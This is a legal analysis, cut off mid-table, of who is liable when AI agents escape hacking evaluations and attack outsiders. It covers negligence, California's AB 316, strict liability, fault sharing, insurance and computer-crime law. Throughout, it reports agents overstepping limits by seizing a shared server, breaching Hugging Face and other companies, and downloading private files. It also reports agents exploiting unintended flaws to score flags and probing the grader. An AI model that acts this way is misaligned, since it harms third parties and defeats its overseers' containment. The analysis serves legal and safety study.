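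An attack by AI agents is foreseeable if a reasonable company would have expected such agents to get out and attack somebody's systems, even if it couldn't have predicted the exact route or victim. OpenAI could argue that nobody could have predicted what its agents did. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said that a negligence case might examine whether the breach was "just sort of an unavoidable accident", according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* In a lawsuit against OpenAI, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The complaint gives only one side's case, but OpenAI's staff had found agents in control of a shared server days before the attack, which supports that claim.

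Each incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, warned that OpenAI could rely on the lack of precedent if someone sued it, but that later defendants could not, according to the same AFP article, republished by eNCA. Anthropic's first incident happened in April 2026, before any developer had disclosed such a breach. AISI's agents began attacking outsiders on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Suing a foreign government body would raise separate problems, but a private evaluator in the same position would have found it hard to argue that the attacks were unforeseeable.

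The plaintiff must also say what the defendant should have done differently. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns against treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as the same, since they seem to have come from different failures of control. A plaintiff suing Anthropic would point to the connection that nobody tested, while the better argument against OpenAI is that it reconnected its agents to the package server on 7 July after they had taken it over.

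### Industry custom

Developers may reply that everyone else tested models in the same way. Courts treat custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. In the best-known case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the storm warnings, and most tug owners did not supply one. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner responsible anyway, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

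AISI says switching off safeguards during capability evaluations is common practice. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court could accept that practice and still find the whole field careless for running such tests without live monitoring.

Custom can also help the plaintiff. OpenAI already ran its reasoning monitors on most of its internal coding work, though not on the evaluations that led to the breach. That is good evidence that the precaution was available and affordable. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could go further and penalize a developer whose wrong leads to a catastrophe if it had omitted a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the harm.

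### Weighing a precaution against the risk

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was away. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of taking precautions (B). An owner fails to take reasonable care when B is less than P times L, meaning the burden of the precaution is smaller than the loss it would be expected to prevent. Courts seldom have real figures for these variables, so they mostly use the formula to guide their reasoning.

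Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs. As a rough example, suppose that each incident cost its victim $1 million, an invented figure. The expected loss is then $3 million, or about $21 a run. The costs and effects of the precautions below are also invented.

| Precaution | Cost for all runs | Loss prevented | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every route to the internet before the tests | $20,000 | $2.85 million (95%) | Yes |
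| Automated monitoring, at $5 a run | About $705,000 | $1.5 million (half) | Yes, if it is the only precaution |
| A person reads every record, at $100 a run | About $14.1 million | $3 million (all) | No |

Whether the formula requires monitoring depends on the developer's other precautions. Once the developer has checked the connections, only $150,000 of expected loss remains. Monitoring would reduce that by $75,000, far less than monitoring costs. The formula therefore seems to conflict with defence in depth, which security engineers regard as basic.

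That result depends on the assumption that no incident can cost more than $1 million. If one incident in a hundred cost $1 billion, perhaps because an agent disabled a hospital network, the average loss per incident would rise to about $11 million and the expected total to about $33 million. The connection check would reduce that total to $1.65 million, and monitoring would then save about $825,000, more than it costs. The risk of rare disasters can therefore justify paying for a second safeguard, but three fairly mild incidents provide almost no evidence of how likely such disasters are.

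All these calculations start from a count that Anthropic made in July, after the incidents. Negligence, however, depends on what a reasonable developer would have estimated before the runs began. The outcome alone does not prove that the developer was careless or careful. The harmful package that Mythos 5 published could easily have reached more or fewer outside systems than it did.

Three incidents are also too few to estimate the underlying risk precisely. If the runs were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval would put the expected number of incidents in a series this long between about 0.6 and 8.8. At the invented loss of $1 million per incident, the expected loss would be $4 to $62 a run. The runs were not independent, however, because all three incidents resulted from an open connection.

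A court can often decide without knowing the true probability. A $20,000 connection check was worth making if a reasonable developer would have put the chance of one $1 million incident in the whole series above about 2%. Setup mistakes are common, and these models had been instructed to break into systems, so it is hard to believe that a careful developer would have put the chance below 2%, even in April. The formula gives a less certain answer about monitoring, because the value of monitoring depends much more on the size of losses that nobody had yet seen.

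### When the model's act breaks the chain

To prove causation, the plaintiff must first show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. Anthropic has practically conceded this by saying that proper isolation would have prevented all its incidents. The case against OpenAI depends on which decision the plaintiff challenges. Stopping the run behind the 27 June alert would probably not have prevented the breach, so a plaintiff who relied only on the decision not to stop it could lose even if the jury thought that decision careless. Cutting the agents off from the server on 5 July probably would have prevented the breach.

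Courts also limit liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. A later event can break the chain of causation if it is extraordinary enough, or independent enough of the original carelessness. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a driver who had not taken his epilepsy medicine had a seizure, drove through a flimsy barrier into a roadworks site and hit a worker. New York's highest court held that the driver's conduct did not automatically break the chain, because the risk of a car entering the site was the reason the contractor should have put up a better barrier.

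The same reasoning applies to a sandbox. An evaluator isolates a hacking agent because it might otherwise attack outsiders, so such an attack does not normally break the chain of causation, even if it takes a surprising form. Mythos 5 got into a security company's systems through a scanner that had installed its package. Probably nobody predicted that route, but isolation is meant to prevent unauthorised access to someone else's systems.

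The developer has a better argument if the harm is different from the kind that made its conduct careless. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) mentions an AI agent that submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. Suppose an agent did this during a hacking test, through a connection that someone had carelessly left open. The developer could argue that leaving the connection open was careless because the agent might hack someone, and that a false accusation is a different kind of harm. The victim would answer that it was careless because an unsupervised model could do any kind of harm on the internet. The outcome would depend on how broadly the court described the risk.

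It is also unclear how courts will classify the model. If they treat it as a machine, its misconduct is a fault in the developer's equipment, and there is no independent actor to blame. If they compare it to a person, a deliberate wrong can break the chain of causation more easily, though not where the developer had good reason to guard against that wrong. OpenAI would have trouble showing that an attack was independent of the company when it had trained the agents, set their task and removed their safeguards.

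### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), codified as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, took effect on 1 January 2026, before any of the known breaches. In civil suits, it bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

In *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers cannot foresee, so courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability and blame. A later California Legislature analysis noted that defendants can already avoid liability when an independent cause produces the harm.

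Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself in a case under California law by arguing that its agents attacked Hugging Face on their own. The law's phrase "modified, or used" also seems broad enough to cover an evaluator that runs another company's model.

But the law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and the text supports that description. Defendants can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that someone else was partly at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage, so AB 316 does not make a developer liable merely because its model did something harmful.

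A developer may not argue that it isn't liable because the agent acted by itself, but it may argue that no reasonable company would have expected an agent to do such a thing. These arguments can sound much alike, so a judge will have to stop defendants from presenting the first as the second. The ban on the first argument will probably matter most in marginal cases, because ordinary causation rules already make it difficult for a developer to blame its agent for a hack.

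### Losses that are only financial

A breached company could win on every point so far and still recover little or nothing. Under the economic-loss rule, a defendant generally has no duty to protect strangers from purely financial losses, meaning losses that do not result from injury to a person or damage to property. The rule has exceptions, mainly where the two sides have a special relationship.

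Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). Accountants negligently prepared a report on a client, and a lender that relied on it gave the client credit and lost money. The lender could not recover in negligence because it had no special relationship with the accountants. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), after a huge leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. Local businesses that lost customers but suffered no property damage could not claim their lost income in negligence. Courts fear that without this limit, one careless act could make someone liable to an endless number of people.

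Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. Its ability to recover these costs may depend on whether a court regards an altered server as damaged property. If so, the cost of repairing the server results from property damage, and the economic loss rule does not bar its recovery. OpenAI's agents gained full control of at least one server and modified a private code repository, which supports the argument that property was damaged. The costs of investigating the intrusion and replacing stolen passwords are harder to connect to any damaged object. Copying data leaves the original intact, so the company whose database Claude Opus 4.7 entered might have an even weaker claim.

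One of Ramakrishnan's hypothetical cases closely resembles these breaches. A model malfunctions and repeatedly enters a company's online database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends a lot of money working out what happened and protecting itself. He concludes that existing tort law offers no redress, and cites *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). In that case, a former Intel employee sent thousands of critical emails to the company's staff. California's Supreme Court held that this was not a trespass to Intel's computers, because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. A company that had lost control of its servers could distinguish its case from Intel's, but a company whose data had only been read might not be able to.

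### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes" and proposes to close some of them by widening the duty of care. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. A hacked company could then claim its financial losses from a careless developer without having to show property damage. In hacking cases, a court could define the duty using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

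Ramakrishnan argues that developers should be treated differently from the accountants in *Ultramares* for several reasons. Many developers have publicly promised governments that they will guard against this sort of behaviour. They also have an unusually close connection to the wrong, because they made the agent and gave it its tendencies. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee who had committed the fraud. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee might commit fraud. A plaintiff could similarly argue that, after 5 July, OpenAI knew or should have known that its agents might behave this way.

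The proposal is difficult to apply because crimes and intentional torts usually depend on what a person knew or wanted. A human who believed what Anthropic had told its models about their internet access might not be guilty of hacking, so it is unclear whether a duty that copies the criminal law would cover Anthropic's incidents. If it did not, the developer's false instructions could help its defence, which would be perverse. Courts could avoid this by asking only what the agent did and whether the developer had taken care to prevent it, but the duty would then no longer follow the criminal law closely.

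Another objection is that a wider duty could discourage useful tests. Capability evaluations give governments and the public information about dangerous models, and developers cannot charge the public for that benefit. Ramakrishnan takes this concern seriously when discussing stricter rules, but thinks negligence handles it better because a court can weigh the benefits of a risky activity. He accepts that negligence liability may also deter too much, since judges can err and lawsuits are expensive even for defendants who win. For these tests the danger seems manageable, because a developer could meet the duty by containing the agents properly, without giving up the test.

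Judges may also think that legislatures should make such a change. Ramakrishnan describes his proposals as modest extensions of existing law, but the economic-loss rule is nearly a century old in its modern form, and courts have refused many times to weaken it.

### Reaching a jury without further proof

His other main proposal concerns proving breach of duty. A victim normally needs evidence of what the developer did wrong, and most of that evidence is inside the company. Independent experts are scarce, and many have ties to the industry. Ramakrishnan points out that several employees of METR, one of the two organisations whose researchers investigated OpenAI's breach, used to work at leading AI companies. He adds that such testers depend on developers for access to models.

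He therefore proposes a malfunction doctrine, under which a model's clearly flawed behavior would be enough to get the victim's case to a jury. The jury could then find the developer negligent without further evidence of breach. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care. A careful developer could still win under either version, unlike under strict liability, which requires a defendant to pay for harm whether or not it was careless.

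Courts already allow a similar inference under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In the English case that made the phrase famous, *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by. He did not have to show who had mishandled the barrel, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless someone has been careless.

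Much depends on what counts as a malfunction. Ramakrishnan offers several possible definitions:

- The model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it.
- It violates clear expectations that society has about safety.
- It acts against the developer's own specific intentions.

The Hugging Face breach seems to meet all of these definitions. OpenAI wanted its agents to hack only certain programs, and it has since called their conduct misaligned. Anthropic's incidents fit the second definition best. Outsiders can reasonably expect a company's practice attacks not to hit their systems, whatever the company has told its model.

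Inferring negligence from the accident itself depends on the assumption that careful developers do not normally have such accidents. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all attacked outsiders in 2026. Either these companies were all careless, or even careful developers cannot prevent such attacks. Carelessness is the better explanation where a test ran with an open internet connection, because an ordinary check would have revealed the connection. The inference is weaker if the alleged failure is in the training, where no comparable check exists.

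Ramakrishnan raises an objection to a malfunction doctrine. When victims have to prove carelessness, their lawyers search for internal documents and expose bad practices, which can shame companies into improving. The doctrine would make that search less necessary. He answers that it would be unfair to burden a victim with extra costs for everyone else's benefit. Plaintiffs also have other reasons to look for such evidence, because proof of serious misconduct can increase damages.

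Ramakrishnan is more worried about disclosure, because any threat of liability gives developers a reason not to look for harm their models have caused. If Anthropic had not searched its old records, or had kept quiet about what it found, the victims might never have known they had a claim. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but doubts that any liability rule can fully solve the problem.

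### Who has sued

Hugging Face has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it would not take legal action "at this time", according to the AFP article on eNCA's site. Two days later he said on CBS News that US law needed to change to deal with such attacks. His first statement does not rule out a later claim, and the deadline for a negligence suit is usually two or three years away.

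The law professor Ahmed Ghappour thinks a suit would be easy to bring. OpenAI's reports would supply much of what a complaint needs. Winning damages would be harder, mainly because of the economic-loss rule.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face breach on 29 September 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST relies on the state's unfair competition law rather than negligence, and wants a court order against further unauthorised access. It alleges that OpenAI employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which is a more serious accusation than carelessness. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

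The four nonprofits that sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November are also seeking a court order under the unfair competition law. That law does not allow private plaintiffs to collect damages, so neither suit will establish what a developer owes a company that its agents have hacked.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced the state's own suit against OpenAI on 16 November. The suit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that endangers the community, and seeks civil penalties. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling the state's investigation, as CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports.

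The state's case could still help a victim who later sues for negligence. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If some of those incidents came before July and staff knew about them, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that the attack on Hugging Face was unforeseeable.

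## Liability without fault, and how a loss is shared

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks a company in Hugging Face's position should not have to prove carelessness. He made the case in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, which the newsletter Transformer published in late July 2026. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* summarised his position as a call for rules like those for people who keep wild animals. Those rules impose strict liability, so the keeper pays for the harm an animal causes even if the keeper was careful. Strict liability would make it easier to hold OpenAI responsible, but it would not settle how much other companies owe if their mistakes contributed.

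### If an employee had done it

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have to pay, but the law treats an AI agent "very differently, at least for now", Weil wrote in a passage that eNCA published. An employer's duty to pay is a form of vicarious liability, which means legal responsibility for someone else's wrong because of a relationship with them. The employer owes the money even if it chose, trained and supervised the employee well, so Weil's proposal is less radical than it may sound.

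An employer is liable only if the employee was doing the job, however badly. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* (Voss, 2026) relays Weil's example of a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who works the door too roughly but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Forbidding the conduct does not always protect the employer. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver blocked a rival's bus against his employer's instructions, and the company still had to pay because he had done it in the course of his work.

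OpenAI's agents are closer to the rough bouncer, because they were working on OpenAI's test, though by means OpenAI had forbidden. The comparison is imperfect, since many joined the attack to learn about the grader or help other agents. But unlike the jealous bouncer, they had no private business to pursue.

The comparison also fails as a legal claim because a model is not a legal person that can commit a tort. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee has committed one. Weil accepts that the claim fails, and he uses the comparison to argue for a new rule, not to describe a claim that Hugging Face could bring today.

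LASST, the nonprofit that sued OpenAI in September, relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argues in its complaint that OpenAI is responsible as both developer and deployer. But AB 316 only removes a defence, so LASST still has to show that OpenAI broke some other law.

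The usual reasons for vicarious liability apply to models. A company profits from the work, controls how it is done and can spread the cost through its prices or insurance. The case for making the company pay is even stronger when the hacker is a model, because the victim has nobody else to sue, whereas the victim of a human hacker could sue the hacker as well as the employer.

### Why reasonable care may not be enough

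Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that courts consider too few of a defendant's choices in negligence cases. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a developer followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built a model with the features in question.

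Strict liability affects how many risky tests a company runs, as well as how carefully it runs them. Suppose a developer takes every precaution a court would require, and each run of a test still costs outsiders $2 on average. Under negligence, the developer pays none of this, so it will do a run worth only $1 to it. Under strict liability, it pays the $2, so it will do only runs worth more than that.

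Weil adds that outsiders have no other way to influence a developer. Customers who are unhappy with a model can switch to a competitor, but the companies that Claude and Gemini broke into had no such leverage.

Even strict liability deters too little when a disaster would cost more than the company owns. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. A court would then have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which would be difficult.

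### Explosives, wild animals and software

Courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Lawfare's examples are keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas. Courts consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can remove it, and how common the activity is. Some also weigh the activity's value to the community.

Keith Porcaro of Duke Law School would add advanced AI to the list. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), he argues that developers themselves say their models are getting better at hacking and their guardrails will never be perfect. He concedes that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to risks of physical harm, not to financial loss or data theft. Hugging Face could therefore face much the same obstacle as in a negligence suit.

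Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Another reason for courts to hesitate is *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990). In that case, a tank car leaked a toxic chemical near Chicago, and the railway company that paid for the clean-up sued the chemical's manufacturer, which had shipped it. Judge Richard Posner rejected strict liability, reasoning that negligence law was enough because careful handling could have prevented the leak.

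The tests left connected to the internet look much like the leaking tank car, since an ordinary check would have made them safe. OpenAI's breach fits liability without fault better, because its agents used flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI could still have cut the agents off from the package server.

Much depends on how a court defines the activity. Christopher Gilrein of TechNet, a technology industry group, opposed a Rhode Island bill by telling legislators that strict liability is for inherently dangerous activities, not for general-purpose technologies used across nearly the whole economy (Gilrein, 2026). This is a good argument against a rule for all AI, but a weaker one against a rule for hacking tests with the filters switched off, which only a few organisations run.

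Animal law also offers a middle course. Harvard Gazette (2026) interviewed a tort scholar about a "Canine Agentic Framework", which distinguishes AI agents that resemble a Pomeranian from those that resemble a wolf. Traditionally, the keeper of a wolf is strictly liable from the start, while a dog's owner is strictly liable only once the owner has reason to know that the particular dog is dangerous. Under the dog rule, Anthropic might have escaped strict liability for its April incident. OpenAI probably would not have for the Hugging Face breach, because it had found its agents in control of a server six days earlier.

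### Would strict liability make testing safer?

Under strict liability, a developer would still have good reason to check its internet connections before a test, because a careful developer has fewer accidents to pay for. This answers another of Gilrein's arguments, that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety because a developer pays even if it can show a court that it was careful.

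A stronger objection is that strict liability could discourage testing, which often benefits the public more than the developer. If developers had to pay for every accident during a test, but not for crimes that strangers later committed with the released model, some would save money by testing less. Weil answers a similar worry about innovation by arguing that if AI is as valuable as people expect, companies will still invest in it after paying for the harm it does. That argument is convincing for AI development as a whole, but less so for a safety test that a company could skip. A government could address this by making such tests compulsory.

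Strict liability, like negligence, gives companies a reason not to look for harm they have already caused. But negligence law also discourages them from looking for dangers in advance, because an engineer's written warning can become evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, the company owes the same compensation with or without the warning, so its staff may look for dangers more freely before an accident, even if the company is no more willing to report it afterwards.

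The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) objected that a model's original developer has little visibility into or control over how others use it. The objection is fair for released models, especially those that anyone can download, but it does not apply to a test that the developer runs or commissions.

### The bills in three states

California has changed which defences are available, while legislators in New York and Rhode Island have proposed to make developers strictly liable.

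| Measure | What triggers it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | A plaintiff alleges that an AI system caused harm, and the defendant developed, modified or used it | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York A8833 | A very large model injures a non-user through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if a human did it, and no user or intermediary intended it or could reasonably have anticipated it | In committee |
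| Rhode Island H 8052 | An AI system causes injury through the same kinds of conduct, and the conduct was neither intended by a user or intermediary nor a result of their negligence | A committee held it for further study on 26 March 2026 |

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) covers models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It has been in committee since January 2026, according to BillTrack50. The two-year session ends this month, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. BillTrack50 also records the Rhode Island committee's decision, a kind of decision that usually ends a bill's chances for the year.

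Weil helped design an earlier version of the Rhode Island bill. He imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable business. The agent then steals people's identities and hides the evidence. In this case the user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken. Victoria Gu, the state senator who sponsored that version of the bill, said it "narrowly focuses on accidental harms" (What's Up Newp, 2025).

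Many torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or wanted. Under both bills, the court presumes that the model had the state of mind a person would have had if they had acted the same way in similar circumstances, unless the developer proves otherwise. Developers also have a defence if the model met the standard of care for a human doing the same work. Under the New York bill, this defeats only the strict liability claim. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026) also makes it a defence to claims under existing law, so it could take away some negligence claims that victims have now.

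Both bills fit the 2026 breaches poorly, because their drafters had customers in mind. OpenAI was both the developer and the user of its models. Read literally, the Rhode Island bill would not make OpenAI strictly liable if the attack resulted from OpenAI's own negligence as a user. Hugging Face would then have to bring an ordinary negligence claim, with its problems over financial losses. Carelessness by Irregular could protect a developer in the same way if a court counted Irregular as a user or intermediary. Legislators could fix this by specifying that the developer and its contractors are neither users nor intermediaries.

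The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill for legislators to copy, would not have helped Hugging Face either, because it applies only to catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

On 30 September, after the breaches, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Wu (2026) first reported the proposal in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. In Europe, lawmakers disagree about whether to revive a plan for AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). A separate EU directive on defective products, including software,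 applies from 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help a hacked company.

### The other parties to a breach

Several parties besides OpenAI contributed to the Hugging Face breach. None was an outside evaluator, but suppose OpenAI had hired one to build and run the test.

The evaluator would be liable for its own carelessness, such as failing to notice an open connection. OpenAI might not be able to shift the whole loss to the evaluator. A company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's negligence, but US courts make an exception for inherently dangerous work, and a test that has agents hack could qualify. OpenAI would also remain liable for its own failure to check.

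JFrog, which makes the package server, sold software with flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. But all complex software has flaws, and a court would want evidence that JFrog wrote or tested it carelessly. OpenAI also chose to rely on it to contain hacking agents, which is a demanding use for a package server.

ExploitGym bears the least responsibility. It warned that some tasks might be impossible, and its results showed that models stray from the intended route. Voss notes that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's experiments, but only 120 counted because it had used a different flaw for the other 90. These warnings count against OpenAI, which had co-authors on the paper.

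The people who left Hugging Face credentials exposed online resemble drivers who leave their keys in the car. American courts have disagreed about whether such a driver must pay when a thief runs someone over. A federal court in Washington, D.C., held a truck's owner liable in *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), but California's Supreme Court ruled in favor of a car's owner in *Richards v. Stanley* (1954).

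Hugging Face may have made its own losses worse, because its alerts did not page anyone in time and one stolen credential opened several systems. But in many states, a defendant who did harm on purpose cannot reduce the damages by pointing to the victim's carelessness. Hugging Face's weak defences might therefore not matter if a court treated the hack as OpenAI's intentional wrong, but they would matter much more in a negligence case.

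The model bears no share of the loss because nobody can collect money from it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but companies hosting or deploying a model may owe a share if their choices contributed to the harm.

### Dividing a $1 million loss

Under comparative fault, the jury gives each party a percentage of the responsibility, and the victim's own percentage reduces the compensation. A few states still deny any compensation to a victim who was even slightly at fault, and many deny it to one who was mostly to blame.

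States also differ on what happens when a defendant cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full amount from any one defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the others, which is called contribution. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the victim bears the risk that one of them cannot pay.

Suppose the breach cost Hugging Face $1 million, the court would compensate the full loss, and the jury chose the percentages below, which are invented.

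| Party | Share of fault | Everyone pays | Evaluator can't pay: joint and several | Evaluator can't pay: several only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 45% | $450,000 | $675,000 | $450,000 |
| Evaluator | 30% | $300,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Software maker | 10% | $100,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Account holder | 5% | $50,000 | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| Benchmark authors | 0% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Victim | 10% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |

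In the joint-and-several column, the remaining defendants divide the evaluator's $300,000 in proportion to their fault. If the evaluator can't pay, that costs the victim nothing under this rule but $300,000 under the other. California uses joint and several liability for financial losses, which would favour Hugging Face. The developer, unlike the victim, chose the evaluator and could have checked its finances, which is a reason to make it pay for the evaluator's mistake even though that can seem harsh.

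Losses could still be shared under strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would make every leading developer in the chain liable for the whole loss, then divide it among them according to how much each contributed to the harm.

Companies can also redistribute the loss by contract. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to cover what another has to pay. If the evaluator in the example had fully indemnified the developer, and could afford it, the evaluator would end up paying $750,000 and the developer nothing. If the contract capped the indemnity at $200,000, the evaluator would pay $500,000 and the developer $250,000. The victim would receive $900,000 either way, because a contract between two companies cannot reduce what they owe a third party.

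The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use such contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, and its bill would void clauses that force others to indemnify a leading developer. Voiding these clauses makes sense for a test if the evaluator is small. A promise to cover the developer's $450,000 is worth little from a company that would go bankrupt before paying it, and the developer may take less care because it believes it is covered.

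### Insurance when nobody meant to attack

Insurers have not settled how to treat an intrusion that no person intended. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, the law firm Clyde & Co (2026) said insurers would have to consider whether to treat such an intrusion as a traditional cyber event. OpenAI's agents downloaded private files in the Hugging Face incident, as the company's report later showed, although Clyde & Co had written on 24 July that the incident involved no malicious activity such as taking data out. The absence of a human attacker remains a problem because a policy that covers any unauthorised access would probably pay, while one that requires a malicious act by a person might not. Another law firm, Vorys, advised companies to look for gaps between their cyber, professional liability and directors' policies.

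Hugging Face decided not to sue, but if it had cyber insurance, its insurer might still do so. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take its customer's place and sue whoever caused the loss. As Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* observes, a company that does not sue may also have recovered its losses privately, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

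Rune Kvist, whose company insures AI firms, told The Economist that it is "unacceptable" for such a hack to do harm while the victim has only limited means of suing for damages (*Should AI labs like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?*). Kvist's business would probably gain from wider liability, because a developer that owes its victims nothing has little reason to insure against harming them. Weil and Arnold (2025) likewise told a California working group, in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, that insurance probably would not work without liability.

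According to Voss, Weil wants to require insurance from the moment a developer starts using a model internally. Most AI regulation takes effect when a product goes on sale, which would have been too late for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An insurer could also charge more for a badly isolated test, giving the developer a reason to fix it before anything went wrong.

But insurers may not want to cover AI companies. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, a press report from before the breaches, describes their fear of "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk", meaning many claims at once from a single cause. It adds that OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims itself. Related faults in tests run by one evaluator, Irregular, exposed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to possible claims within a few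 months, which shows why insurers worry. If insurers refuse to sell enough cover, victims of a large breach can recover no more than the responsible companies can pay.

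## Computer-crime law and the question of intent

Breaking into someone else's computer is usually a crime, whether or not the victim sues. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face breach, they would read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

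The substitution matters because most serious crimes require both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. OpenAI's agents performed the acts, but they are not legal persons, so no court can convict them. A court could convict OpenAI's employees, but no public evidence shows that any of them meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. In the United States a company can be guilty too, normally because an employee committed the crime while doing the company's work and at least partly for its benefit. If no employee is guilty, the prosecutor has no intent to attribute to the company.

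A criminal who uses a program to rob a bank can't make this argument, because the program carries out the criminal's own plan. Just Security, a website on law and national security, explains that criminal law traditionally holds the operator of a technology responsible. That rule is harder to apply when a system does things its makers and users did not expect.

### The offences in the CFAA

The CFAA protects practically every computer connected to the internet, and the people it can punish include companies. These are the offences in the U.S. Code that come closest to what the agents did:

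| Provision | Conduct | Required state of mind | Longest prison term for a first offence, if nobody is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Getting into a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intentional access | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases, such as information worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(4) | Getting in to further a fraud and obtaining something of value | Knowing access and intent to defraud | 5 years |
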